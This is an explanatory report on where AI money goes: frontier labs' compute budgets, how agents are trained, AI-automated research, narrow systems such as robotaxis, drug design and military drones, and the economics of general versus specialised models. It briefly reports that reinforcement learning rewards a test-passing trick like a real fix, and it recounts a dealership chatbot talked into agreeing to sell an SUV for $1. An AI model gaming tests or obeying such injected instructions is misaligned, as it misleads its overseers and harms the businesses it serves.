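Anthropic's row includes internal use and counts free access as serving, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Z.ai's share is probably high because it had few customers to serve; its revenue was only $27 million in the half-year.

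Final runs also accounted for a minority of research and training compute at these companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. They suggested that a company behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to test the idea. The price of a final run is still a poor guide to what its developer spent on research and training, which for OpenAI was about $10 for every dollar that went into a final run.

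Developers of general models also spend some of this money on narrower ones. Denain and Wu estimated that Hailuo 02, a video generator, accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. OpenAI's total includes spending on Sora Turbo, another video generator. Counting all of these companies' spending as spending on general AI therefore overstates the general share somewhat, though probably not by much at Anthropic, whose business is built around Claude.

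The newer figures for OpenAI are less detailed. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025. Elsewhere, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These figures imply a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with a little over half for research and training. That would be a sharp fall from 74%, but the two numbers come from different sources and may not cover the same things.

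According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's 2025 accounts record $34 billion of costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The writer Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. The payments to Microsoft are consistent with a compute budget of about $17 billion, although they may have covered other things as well.

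No comparable split exists for Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta develop their models inside much larger businesses. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so chips that SpaceX buys may be used to train Claude. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and concluded that the leading developers combined did not use most of it.

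### How developers turn a general model into an agent

Developers build an agent in roughly three stages. They train a model to predict text, train it further on tasks that a computer can score, and then connect it to software that lets it act. The first two stages use most of the computing, and all three matter when interpreting the spending.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, including computer code, and breaks it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its average error,

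L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token that actually came next and p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6.

Predicting varied text well requires a lot of knowledge, because the next token might complete a proof, a recipe or a line of a program. This makes the model general. But a pretrained model only continues text, so developers usually train it next on examples of helpful replies, which produces something like a chatbot.

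The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the training algorithm adjusts it toward those that earn reward. This happens in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. A typical programming environment might contain a piece of software with a known bug, tools for editing files and running programs, and a set of tests. The model works on the bug for as many steps as it needs, then receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

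Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the same fault and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25. In one common method, the algorithm scores each attempt by how far it beat the average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average. The two successful attempts score 0.75 and the six failures score −0.25 each. The algorithm makes every step in the successful attempts more likely and every step in the failures less likely, in proportion to these scores. A single update can reinforce useless steps that happened to be in a successful attempt, but these errors tend to average out over many thousands of tasks.

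A model earns more reward if it runs the tests early, reads the error messages and tries something else when its first idea fails. Training therefore strengthens these habits, which also make a system useful as an agent, without a programmer having to write down how to repair software. The environment scores only the result, so an attempt that passes the tests by an unintended trick earns the same reward as a real repair.

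Automatic scoring also affects which kinds of agent developers can train most easily. A computer can check a program or the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds. A business plan is much harder to score, so a developer who wants to train on such work must pay experts to judge it, have another model judge it, or find some part of the task that has a definite answer.

In the third stage, the developer connects the model to an ordinary program that gives it an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model writes a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is reading. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or reaches a limit. Because a model can read only so much text at once, the program may also keep a memory, often a file of notes, that the model can consult later.

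Building this loop costs much less than training a model, and an outside company can do it with a rented model. Running it can be expensive, because an agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, while a chatbot may answer a question in one reply. Some of what developers spend on serving customers therefore already goes to running agents.

### Reinforcement learning and training environments

Developers publish very little about their spending on reinforcement learning, which would be the closest measure of what they spend on making agents. It would be an imperfect measure, because they also use the technique to make chatbots more polite or better at mathematics.

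OpenAI started with existing models such as GPT-4o and used reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to reason at length before answering. In its estimate for 2024, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% of the computation used for the base models. The estimate covers only the final training runs, so experiments with reinforcement learning could have used far more computation.

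A share of computation also understates the share of money. During reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating attempts, and chips do this less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, and an appendix to their article gives an even lower range, 1% to 10%. Suppose the true figures are 25% and 10%. Each calculation in reinforcement learning then costs 2.5 times as much, and if it makes up a tenth of the calculations, its share of the cost is

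(0.1 × 2.5) / (0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9) ≈ 22%.

The balance has probably shifted a lot since 2024. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI used less computation in the final training of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, because it relied more on post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning). Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it learned how to scale up post-training productively. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably still took more total computation than GPT-4.5.

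The environments are a separate expense, since someone has to design the tasks, build the simulated software and check that the scoring works. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The report describes only a discussion, so Anthropic may have spent more or less. $1 billion in a year would still be modest compared with the at least $5.93 billion of compute that went to training, research and internal use in six months. The price of environments alone would greatly understate the effort to build agents, because the chips that run them cost more.

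### Paying to automate AI research

Developers have been more open about agents that do AI research. In his newsletter thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described "closing the loop" as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus. The phrase means recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. On his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this.

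Mowshowitz was paraphrasing a long legal document, and "core" is his judgement. The amended prospectus gives more direct support. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote there that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and meeting it would trigger additional safety rules.

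A company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful. It also has a legal reason to disclose every risk it can think of, and this passage appears among the risks. The statement could still be true, but both motives are reasons to look for measurements.

The available measurements come from Anthropic itself. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That figure is little evidence of who chose the work, since an engineer might specify a change in detail and have Claude write the code. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a closer measure, estimating how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from under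 1% in February.

Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model or miss the mistakes that model missed, and no outsider has published a check of the ratings. A constant error would distort Claude's estimated share more than the trend, but the error may have changed if Anthropic switched to newer models as raters. The index is reasonable evidence that Claude's role grew quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that the true share is close to a quarter.

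In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. It also claimed to have reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the intern and set the research priorities. The 2028 system would presumably need to take over more of those decisions, which would put it near the top of both the generality and autonomy scales.

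Neither company has published the cost of this work, and it would be hard to isolate. When Claude runs an experiment at Anthropic, the computing is counted under training, research and internal use, just as it would be if a person had run it. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so its minimum spending on that category in the first half works out to more than $1.1 million per employee, including the many who do no research. Having that much computing per person gives a developer a reason to want systems that can decide for themselves what to run next.

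### Why nobody can total the spending on agents

None of these companies reports spending on agents as a separate budget line, and better bookkeeping would only partly reveal the amount. Accountants would call pretraining a joint cost because it supports both chatbots and agents, and any division of that cost between them depends on a convention.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and another $30 million on reinforcement learning to make the model a better agent. Customers then use the finished model as an agent 60% of the time and as a chatbot the rest. There are at least three defensible answers to how much the developer spent on agents:

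- Counting only the extra cost of making the model an agent gives $30 million, or 23% of the total.
- Adding 60% of the pretraining cost, in line with use, gives $90 million, or 69%.
- Counting everything the agent needed in order to exist gives the full $130 million.

The first answer is useful for estimating what a developer would save by selling only chatbots. The third is better for judging whether there is enough money to build an agent, which is closer to the concern about risk. A sceptic and someone worried about risk could read the same accounts and honestly report figures that differ by a factor of four.

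Even if everyone used the same convention, the accounts would not contain the numbers needed to apply it. Anthropic's published figures do not separate experiments on agents from experiments on making models cheaper to run, or from safety research. The $2.38 billion it spent on serving paying customers covers both brief answers and long programming sessions. Developers could probably use their billing records to estimate how much computing goes to sessions in which a model takes many steps without a new instruction. Publishing that estimate would be useful, though it would cover only the use of models and not the cost of training them.

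## Money for narrower systems

Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into AI that drives cars, designs drugs, works in warehouses or guides weapons. Developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that other products can build on) received $87 billion, or 41%, of the $211 billion in venture money that Crunchbase counted for AI companies in 2025, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026). Robotics and defence received 11%, which is about $23 billion if the percentage refers to the same total. Software for fields such as health and security received 15%, and infrastructure, much of which serves general models, received 19%.

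### Self-driving cars

In February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet controls, announced a $16 billion funding round at a $126 billion valuation (*Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). This is probably the largest sum anyone has raised for a narrow system. But Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) cited an earlier report that Alphabet would supply $13 billion of it. If so, other investors put in about $3 billion, and the round is weaker evidence of outside demand than its size suggests.

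Two smaller rivals also raised money in 2026. *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month* (Keay, 2026) lists $750 million for Waabi in January and $1.2 billion for Wayve in February. Companies raised much less in 2025. Waymo's previous outside round, of $5.6 billion, was in 2024, and the largest sums in 2025 probably came from the Hong Kong listings of the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide, which together raised about $1.2 billion.

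A typical self-driving program predicts where nearby road users will go, generates possible paths for the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. In a simplified form,

path* = arg min [w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort],

where engineers choose the weights w or fit them to recordings of good driving. Real objectives have many more terms, and companies keep the details private. The search is only over ways to steer, brake and accelerate, so a better score can never come from doing something other than driving.

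Waymo and its regulators also limit where and how the cars operate. In Las Vegas, the cars serve an area of about 24 square miles, and Nevada's transport authority attached operating conditions to its approval, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from all freeways starting 11 November 2026. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that three cars had driven into a construction closure on 5 November, and that the next day another had tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May over similar incidents, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in late July.

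The incidents qualify the idea that a robotaxi operates in a small world with outcomes listed in advance. Road crews can change the roads overnight, and Waymo's first correction did not solve the problem.

Even so, the safety record is the best-measured result in any of the four fields. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, up to March 2026, with human driving in the same areas and found 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, described in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (Harvey, 2025), found 85% fewer. The newer analysis is the company's own. Its human benchmarks cover surface streets, according to Waymo's safety data page, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cars are safe on freeways.

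Quartz (2026) reported another reservation, that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would on average be involved in fewer than three deaths over Waymo's total distance.

### Drug discovery and biology

Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in 2025 and another $2.1 billion in 2026, which it announced in May (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Google DeepMind set up the company in 2021 to commercialise AlphaFold, its protein-structure model, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). Its competitors raised less. Insilico Medicine, for example, raised about $290 million when it listed in Hong Kong in December 2025.

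Researchers train a structure predictor to minimise the difference between the atom positions it predicts and those that laboratories have measured. Drug design adds a search, in which software proposes molecules and scores each one on properties such as how tightly it should bind to a target protein and how toxic it might be. This search makes the software an optimiser, but its output is a list of candidate molecules, and chemists have to make and test a candidate before it can affect anyone.

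The strongest published result comes from Insilico. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu and colleagues gave 71 patients with a fatal lung-scarring disease a placebo or one of three doses of a drug that Insilico had found and designed with AI. After 12 weeks, the volume of air patients could forcibly breathe out had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 on the placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the benefit could be smaller in a larger trial. The trial tested only the drug, so it doesn't show whether chemists would have found something as good without AI.

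Isomorphic plans to spend part of its new money on developing its own drug candidates. Laboratory work and clinical trials are expensive, so only a small share of the money invested in an AI drug company may go to AI.

### Robotics

The data firms disagree even more about robotics than about AI as a whole. For 2025, Crunchbase counted $15 billion, according to vc.ru's *Глобальные инвестиции в стартапы из сферы робототехники с начала 2026 года* (2026), while PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* gave $27.6 billion across 1,009 deals and Keay about $35 billion. The firms presumably define robotics differently. Crunchbase's largest robotics round of early 2026, for instance, was $1.75 billion for Saronic, a maker of unmanned military boats that another analyst might list under defence.

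Still, Crunchbase's own series shows clear growth in 2026. The total had reached $18.8 billion by around mid-year. The third quarter brought $9.9 billion, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* (2026).

A warehouse robot's controller chooses joint movements that get an object from one place to another without dropping it or hitting anything. The robot's reach, strength and battery limit what it can do, as does the site where its owner puts it. Published results are mostly counts of work done. According to the conference organiser RAISE Summit, a humanoid robot made by Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Beer (2026) reported in *AI Is Getting a Body*, written for a venture firm that invests in robotics, that a humanoid called Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at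 a warehouse in Georgia. Without error rates or a comparison with human workers, these counts show little more than that the robots can do one repetitive job for months.

### Military systems

Anduril, an American weapons company, raised $2.5 billion in 2025 and $5 billion in May 2026. The second round doubled its valuation to $61 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Germany's Helsing raised €600 million ($706 million) in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *German defense tech startup Helsing in talks over $1.2B funding round* (2026). It raised another $1.8 billion in July 2026, in what Defense News (2026) called the largest round ever for a European defence start-up.

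Only part of this money pays for AI. Anduril makes missile engines and radar systems as well as drones, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would spend its 2025 round on acquisitions, hiring, new products and a large factory in Ohio. Helsing began with battlefield software but has expanded into hardware. It now develops autonomous strike drones, underwater surveillance systems and software that pilots aircraft, according to *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed* (Coulter, 2026).

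The guidance software in a strike drone is designed to recognise and reach a target, even when jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. Range, fuel and payload limit the drone physically. The other limits are rules, such as the area it may search and whether a person must approve the strike, and an army can change rules quickly in wartime. Helsing has said that a person keeps control of its HX-2 drone's critical decisions.

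Ukraine is already using Helsing's products, according to *German Defense Start-Up Sets New VC Record* (2026) from GTAI, the German government's trade agency. Neither the company nor the Ukrainian forces publish independently checked hit rates. New Kerala's *Anduril Industries Raises $5B, Hits $61B Valuation in Series H* (2026) puts Anduril's 2025 revenue at $2.2 billion, which is evidence that governments want the products but doesn't measure how well they work. One of the few public scores comes from a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five simulated dogfights to none. The simulator gave the program accurate information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors.

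### How the sums and the computing compare

The 2026 funding rounds of Waymo, Isomorphic, Anduril and Helsing total $24.9 billion. That is about a fifth of the $132 billion that, according to Kommersant, OpenAI alone raised in the first nine months of the year. Much of the $24.9 billion also pays for cars, factories and clinical trials.

The difference in training compute is larger still. Researchers usually estimate the computation needed to train a language model, or a biology model of similar design, as

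C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of tokens it reads in training. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is among the largest biology models with published training details. It learned to predict DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and read 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of DNA. This gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

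OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's ranges for its chips and training time allow a rough estimate. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used in training. With 60,000 chips running for 120 days at a quarter of that speed, the total is

60,000 × (120 × 86,400) × 0.25 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶.

GPT-4.5 therefore used about 70 times as much computation as Evo 2. The low ends of the ranges for chips, days and efficiency give a ratio of about 20, and the high ends give about 220. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a little over 200 times as many as Evo 2. Newer language models have probably used more, and a company such as Isomorphic may have trained a larger biology model without publishing the details. Waymo hasn't published a comparable figure for its driving software, so a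 ratio for driving would be a guess.

At $2 per chip-hour and the same efficiency, a training run the size of Evo 2's would cost about $5 million. A university or a modest start-up could therefore afford to train a leading biology model. People would still build such models if investors withdrew most of their money from biology. This matters both to those who want more of these models and to those who worry about their misuse.

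### A moving boundary

Some of the money in these four fields funds attempts to build general-purpose systems. *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), by the venture firm F-Prime, separates "vertical" robotics companies, which serve one industry, from "general purpose" ones, which build humanoids or foundation models for robots. Skild AI, which belongs in the second group, raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 to develop what vc.ru described as a universal brain for any robot and any task.

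Investors have paid a great deal for this prospect. Activant Capital, another investment firm, compared Figure with the Japanese manufacturer FANUC. Figure was worth $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots, while FANUC was worth about $36 billion after installing more than a million. FANUC's robots mostly repeat movements that an engineer has specified. Figure's valuation makes sense only if one model can learn many kinds of physical work, much as one language model learned many kinds of writing. If that happens, investment now counted as robotics will have funded a general system that controls a robot.

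Driving companies have run similar experiments. In *EMMA* (2024), Waymo's researchers trained Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to take in camera images and write out a path for the car. The resulting model performed well on standard driving tests, but the researchers reported that it could handle only a few frames of video, did not use laser or radar sensors and needed a lot of computation. EMMA was a research project, and Waymo did not use it to carry passengers, but it shows that a company can now make a driving system by narrowing a general one.

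Most companies that make specialized office software already start with a general model. They add instructions, a search function for the customer's documents and an interface designed for a profession such as law or accounting. An investor may classify a product for lawyers as legal AI, although most of its ability comes from a model that can also do unrelated tasks.

### Narrow abilities and narrow marketing

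To tell a narrower system from a general one, it is more useful to know what limits the product than what it is called. A system limited by its trained model cannot do other tasks, whatever anyone asks of it, but someone can remove a limit in the instructions or interface in minutes.

A simple example is the chatbot that Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, offered on its website in 2023 to answer customers' questions about cars. It ran on ChatGPT, and Business Insider reported in December that visitors had soon tried other requests. One visitor got it to write a computer program for a problem in fluid dynamics. Another told it to agree with anything a customer proposed, and it accepted an offer of $1 for a large SUV. The dealership took the chatbot down.

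The fluid dynamics request was a good test because nobody deliberately builds that ability into a car-sales assistant. The model already had it, and only the instructions about cars made the dealership's product narrow. With different instructions, the same model could have tutored students in chemistry.

The chatbot was still a tool, since it could only write replies. If the vendor had connected it to the dealership's inventory and contract software, the $1 sale might have gone through. So a buyer has to ask about a product's permissions separately from its abilities.

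The test can make a general model look narrow. A product may refuse an unrelated request because of a filter, even though the underlying model could carry it out. Only someone with direct access to the model can tell, and most customers don't have that access. A system such as EMMA is even harder to classify, because training it to drive may have erased some of Gemini's other abilities or only left no way to use them. Waymo's robotaxis and AlphaFold are much easier to classify, because they have no way to receive a question about fluid dynamics and learned nothing that would help answer it.

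### Harm without generality

Very narrow systems can still hurt people. In biology, the main fear is that someone will use design software to make a toxin or a virus. The 40,000 potentially toxic molecules proposed by the drug model were small chemical compounds, but later work has examined proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. They used freely available design tools to produce tens of thousands of versions of 72 toxins and other hazardous proteins, with altered sequences meant to keep the same function.

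Some of the screening programs missed many of these protein versions. After developers updated them, the programs caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. But the study found a gap in an existing safeguard with only narrow software and a few researchers.

Autonomous weapons are dangerous both when they fail and when they work. A drone might mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, and cheap drones that need few operators could make it easier to start or prolong a war. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, hosts an incident monitor. Its entry *Helsing Raises $1.8 Billion to Expand AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) lists the funding round as a plausible future hazard but records no actual harm. Software wrote the entry, so it deserves little weight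 as an expert judgement. Battlefield evidence is also hard to obtain, because outsiders who examine a wreck usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

Pricing algorithms can cause harm that nobody intended. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers. Each seller used a program that saw the latest prices, kept a table of how much profit it expected from each possible response and updated the table after every round. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the outcome as

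Δ = (π − πₙ) / (πₘ − πₙ),

where π is the average profit the programs earned, πₙ is the profit under ordinary competition and πₘ is the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly. Δ is 0 for full competition and 1 for perfect collusion. It usually came out between 0.7 and 0.9. If competition yielded a profit of 10 and monopoly 20, the programs would have earned between 17 and 19.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other. The rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how human cartels hold together. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than most real sellers could run, so the simulation alone is weak evidence about real markets.

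In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations. They had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose by more than a quarter when both appeared to have adopted it, but did not rise when only one had. This fits the idea that the programs had learned to avoid competing, though adoption may have coincided with other changes.

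None of these cases involves losing control to a dangerous optimiser. A person who designs a toxin wants the result, and so does an army that launches a drone at the right target. A drone that loses its radio link and hits the wrong target is out of its operator's control for that flight, but it cannot copy itself or plan to avoid being grounded. When California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, Waymo could stop sending them there.

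The pricing programs come closest, because nobody programmed or requested their behaviour. They raise profit U and ignore the cost C to motorists, as in Naudé's formula. But a station owner can switch the program off at any time, though the owner has no reason to because it is making money. Competition law is a suitable remedy for that, as safety rules are for robotaxis and screening is for DNA orders. Each remedy relies on a person or company being able to change what the system does.

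Narrow systems could still make general ones more dangerous. An agent that can run software can use a protein design tool without having learned protein design itself. The low cost of leading biology models therefore also matters to people who worry mainly about general agents.

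## Why general models attract more capital than specialised ones

Investors have put more money into general models than specialised ones, even though one leading general model costs as much as dozens of specialised models the size of Evo 2. This is probably because a developer can build a general model once and sell it in hundreds of markets, while a company that makes specialised models has to train a new one for each market.

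### One large cost or many small ones

Suppose a general model costs G to build and sells in n markets, and that running it in one market costs g over its lifetime. A specialised model for one market costs S to build and s to run. The general model is the cheaper way to serve an average market when

G/n + g < S + s.

Suppose a general model costs $5 billion to build and serves 500 markets, while each single-market specialised model costs $20 million to build. The general model then costs $10 million per market, half as much as a specialised model. If both cost the same to run, the general model is cheaper if it serves more than 250 markets.

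Running costs can reverse this. On these figures, the specialised model costs less overall in any market where the general one costs over $10 million more to run. If, again for illustration, each request costs 2 cents on the general model and 0.2 cents on the specialised one, the difference passes $10 million after about 556 million requests.

| Requests over the model's life | General model | Specialised model |
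|---|---|---|
| 200 million | $10m + $4m = $14m | $20m + $0.4m = $20.4m |
| 1 billion | $10m + $20m = $30m | $20m + $2m = $22m |

The two cost the same at about 556 million requests. A tenfold gap in running costs is realistic. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) puts the cost of serving a model with 7 billion parameters at between a tenth and a thirtieth of that for one with 70 to 175 billion. A thirtyfold gap would lower the break-even point only to about 517 million requests, so the number of requests matters more than the exact size of the gap.

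If the busiest markets switch to specialised models, the remaining markets must cover the whole $5 billion. With 300 markets left, each covers $16.7 million, still less than $20 million. With 200 left, each covers $25 million, and the general model loses its advantage even where running costs are small.

A general developer has some protection against this, because it has already spent the $5 billion and can accept any price above its running cost. In the market with 200 million requests, it could charge a little over $4 million, while a newcomer would need $20.4 million to break even. An investor who expects such a price cut will probably not fund the newcomer.

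Serving many markets from the same chips also saves money. Suppose demand in each of 100 markets averages 100 requests a second, with a standard deviation of 50, and a company wants capacity for two standard deviations above the average. Separate systems would each need capacity for 200 requests a second, or 20,000 in total. If demand varies independently, a shared system needs 100 × 100 + 2 × 50 × √100 = 11,000, which is 45% less. Real savings are smaller because most offices are busy at the same hours. Belcak and colleagues, who favour small models, acknowledged that specialised models are harder to keep fully used, though they expected better scheduling software to narrow the gap.

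### Other reasons to fund a general model

Skills that a model learns in one field can help in another, and developers of specialised models seem to take this into account. Bloomberg included general text when it trained its finance model, BloombergGPT. When Google adapted its small general model Gemma 3 into the medical model MedGemma, it limited medical images to about 12% of the material in the main pretraining stage, partly to preserve the model's general reasoning. A specialised developer therefore has to pay for general training or build on a general model that someone else has trained.

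The economist Timothy Bresnahan describes general purpose technologies as widely used, capable of continuing improvement and useful for further invention in the industries that adopt them. He writes that reusing such a technology creates increasing returns to scale and scope. But these returns go to society as a whole, and the company that made the original invention may collect only a small part of them.

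Gains from scale are also fairly predictable. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error L tends to fall with training computation C along a curve of roughly this form:

L = E + k / Cᵃ,

where E is error that no amount of computation removes, and k and a are constants fitted to smaller training runs. If a were 0.05, ten times as much computation would cut the removable error by about 11%. A developer can therefore tell investors roughly how much better the next model will predict text, which a drug company cannot do for its next clinical trial. The curve doesn't predict revenue, however, and a modest drop in error may be worth a great deal to customers or very little. Specialised models also improve with scale, but their developers may run out of data from the field.

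Venture investors have a further reason to prefer general models, because they can lose no more than their stake and a few very large successes can pay for many failures. In an invented example, a legal AI company has a 50% chance of returning three times an investment, and a new general developer has a 3% chance of returning 100 times. The average return is 1.5 times the stake for the legal company and 3 times for the general developer. A fund with many such investments would prefer the general developers, even though 97% of them would return nothing. The argument applies best to young companies. Investors who bought Anthropic shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion cannot expect a hundredfold gain, because the company would then be worth more than the world's annual economic output.

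Past spending also draws capital to general models. Belcak and colleagues cited an estimate of $57 billion for the cloud infrastructure that hosts large models, and argued that this spending had led engineers to design tools for central hosting and neglect small models on local machines. If they are right, some of the money goes to general models out of habit.

### Tests of general against specialised models

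The cost comparison assumes that both models do the job equally well, an assumption researchers have been testing since 2023. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reported that the 50-billion-parameter finance model beat others of similar size on financial tasks and sometimes matched models several times larger. *FinGPT* (2023) estimated that BloombergGPT cost about $2.67 million to train and noted that such a model quickly goes out of date, so its owner has to pay to retrain it.

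Later that year, Nori and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to get specialist performance from a general model without any medical training. For each exam question, their software added similar solved questions to the prompt, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The software repeated this with the answer options reordered and combined the answers. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, this method, called Medprompt, matched or beat specialised medical training on standard tests. Medprompt avoids the inequality's fixed cost S but raises the running cost g, because the model answers each question several times.

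*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's tests of MedGemma, a specialised model, against Gemma 3, the general model it came from, and against much larger general models. The table gives results for the 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma 3, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chest X-ray figures are F1 scores, which account for both missed findings and false alarms, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

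| Task | MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Harder specialist questions | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Skin images | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Retina images | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |

Medical training helped on every task, but the larger general model still scored higher on written questions, for which its training data presumably included plenty of relevant text. MedGemma scored much higher on images of slides and retinas, which rarely appear on the open internet. Its training data included other images from the same collections, which gave it an advantage, but it also scored higher on a set of chest X-rays that was not in its training data. The smallest MedGemma cost about 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates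 from 2025, so newer general models may have closed some of the gaps.

Physicians have also compared finished products, with contradictory results. OpenEvidence, the best-known specialised product, answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Their most persuasive test used 100 real clinical questions, and three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer.

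Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse the same month. They asked 149 physicians to choose between pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 real questions, and scored each system by

(wins − losses) / comparisons.

OpenEvidence scored +24.7% on accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about −2%, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1%. GPT-5.5 may have scored lower partly because its answers were usually shorter and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

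OpenEvidence ran the survey for this second study, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished it. OpenEvidence also accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which they denied. The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. NYU drew its real questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues drew theirs from OpenEvidence, so each study favoured the kind of product its questions came from. On questions from HealthBench, a separate test set, OpenEvidence's accuracy score in the second study fell to +14.1%. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

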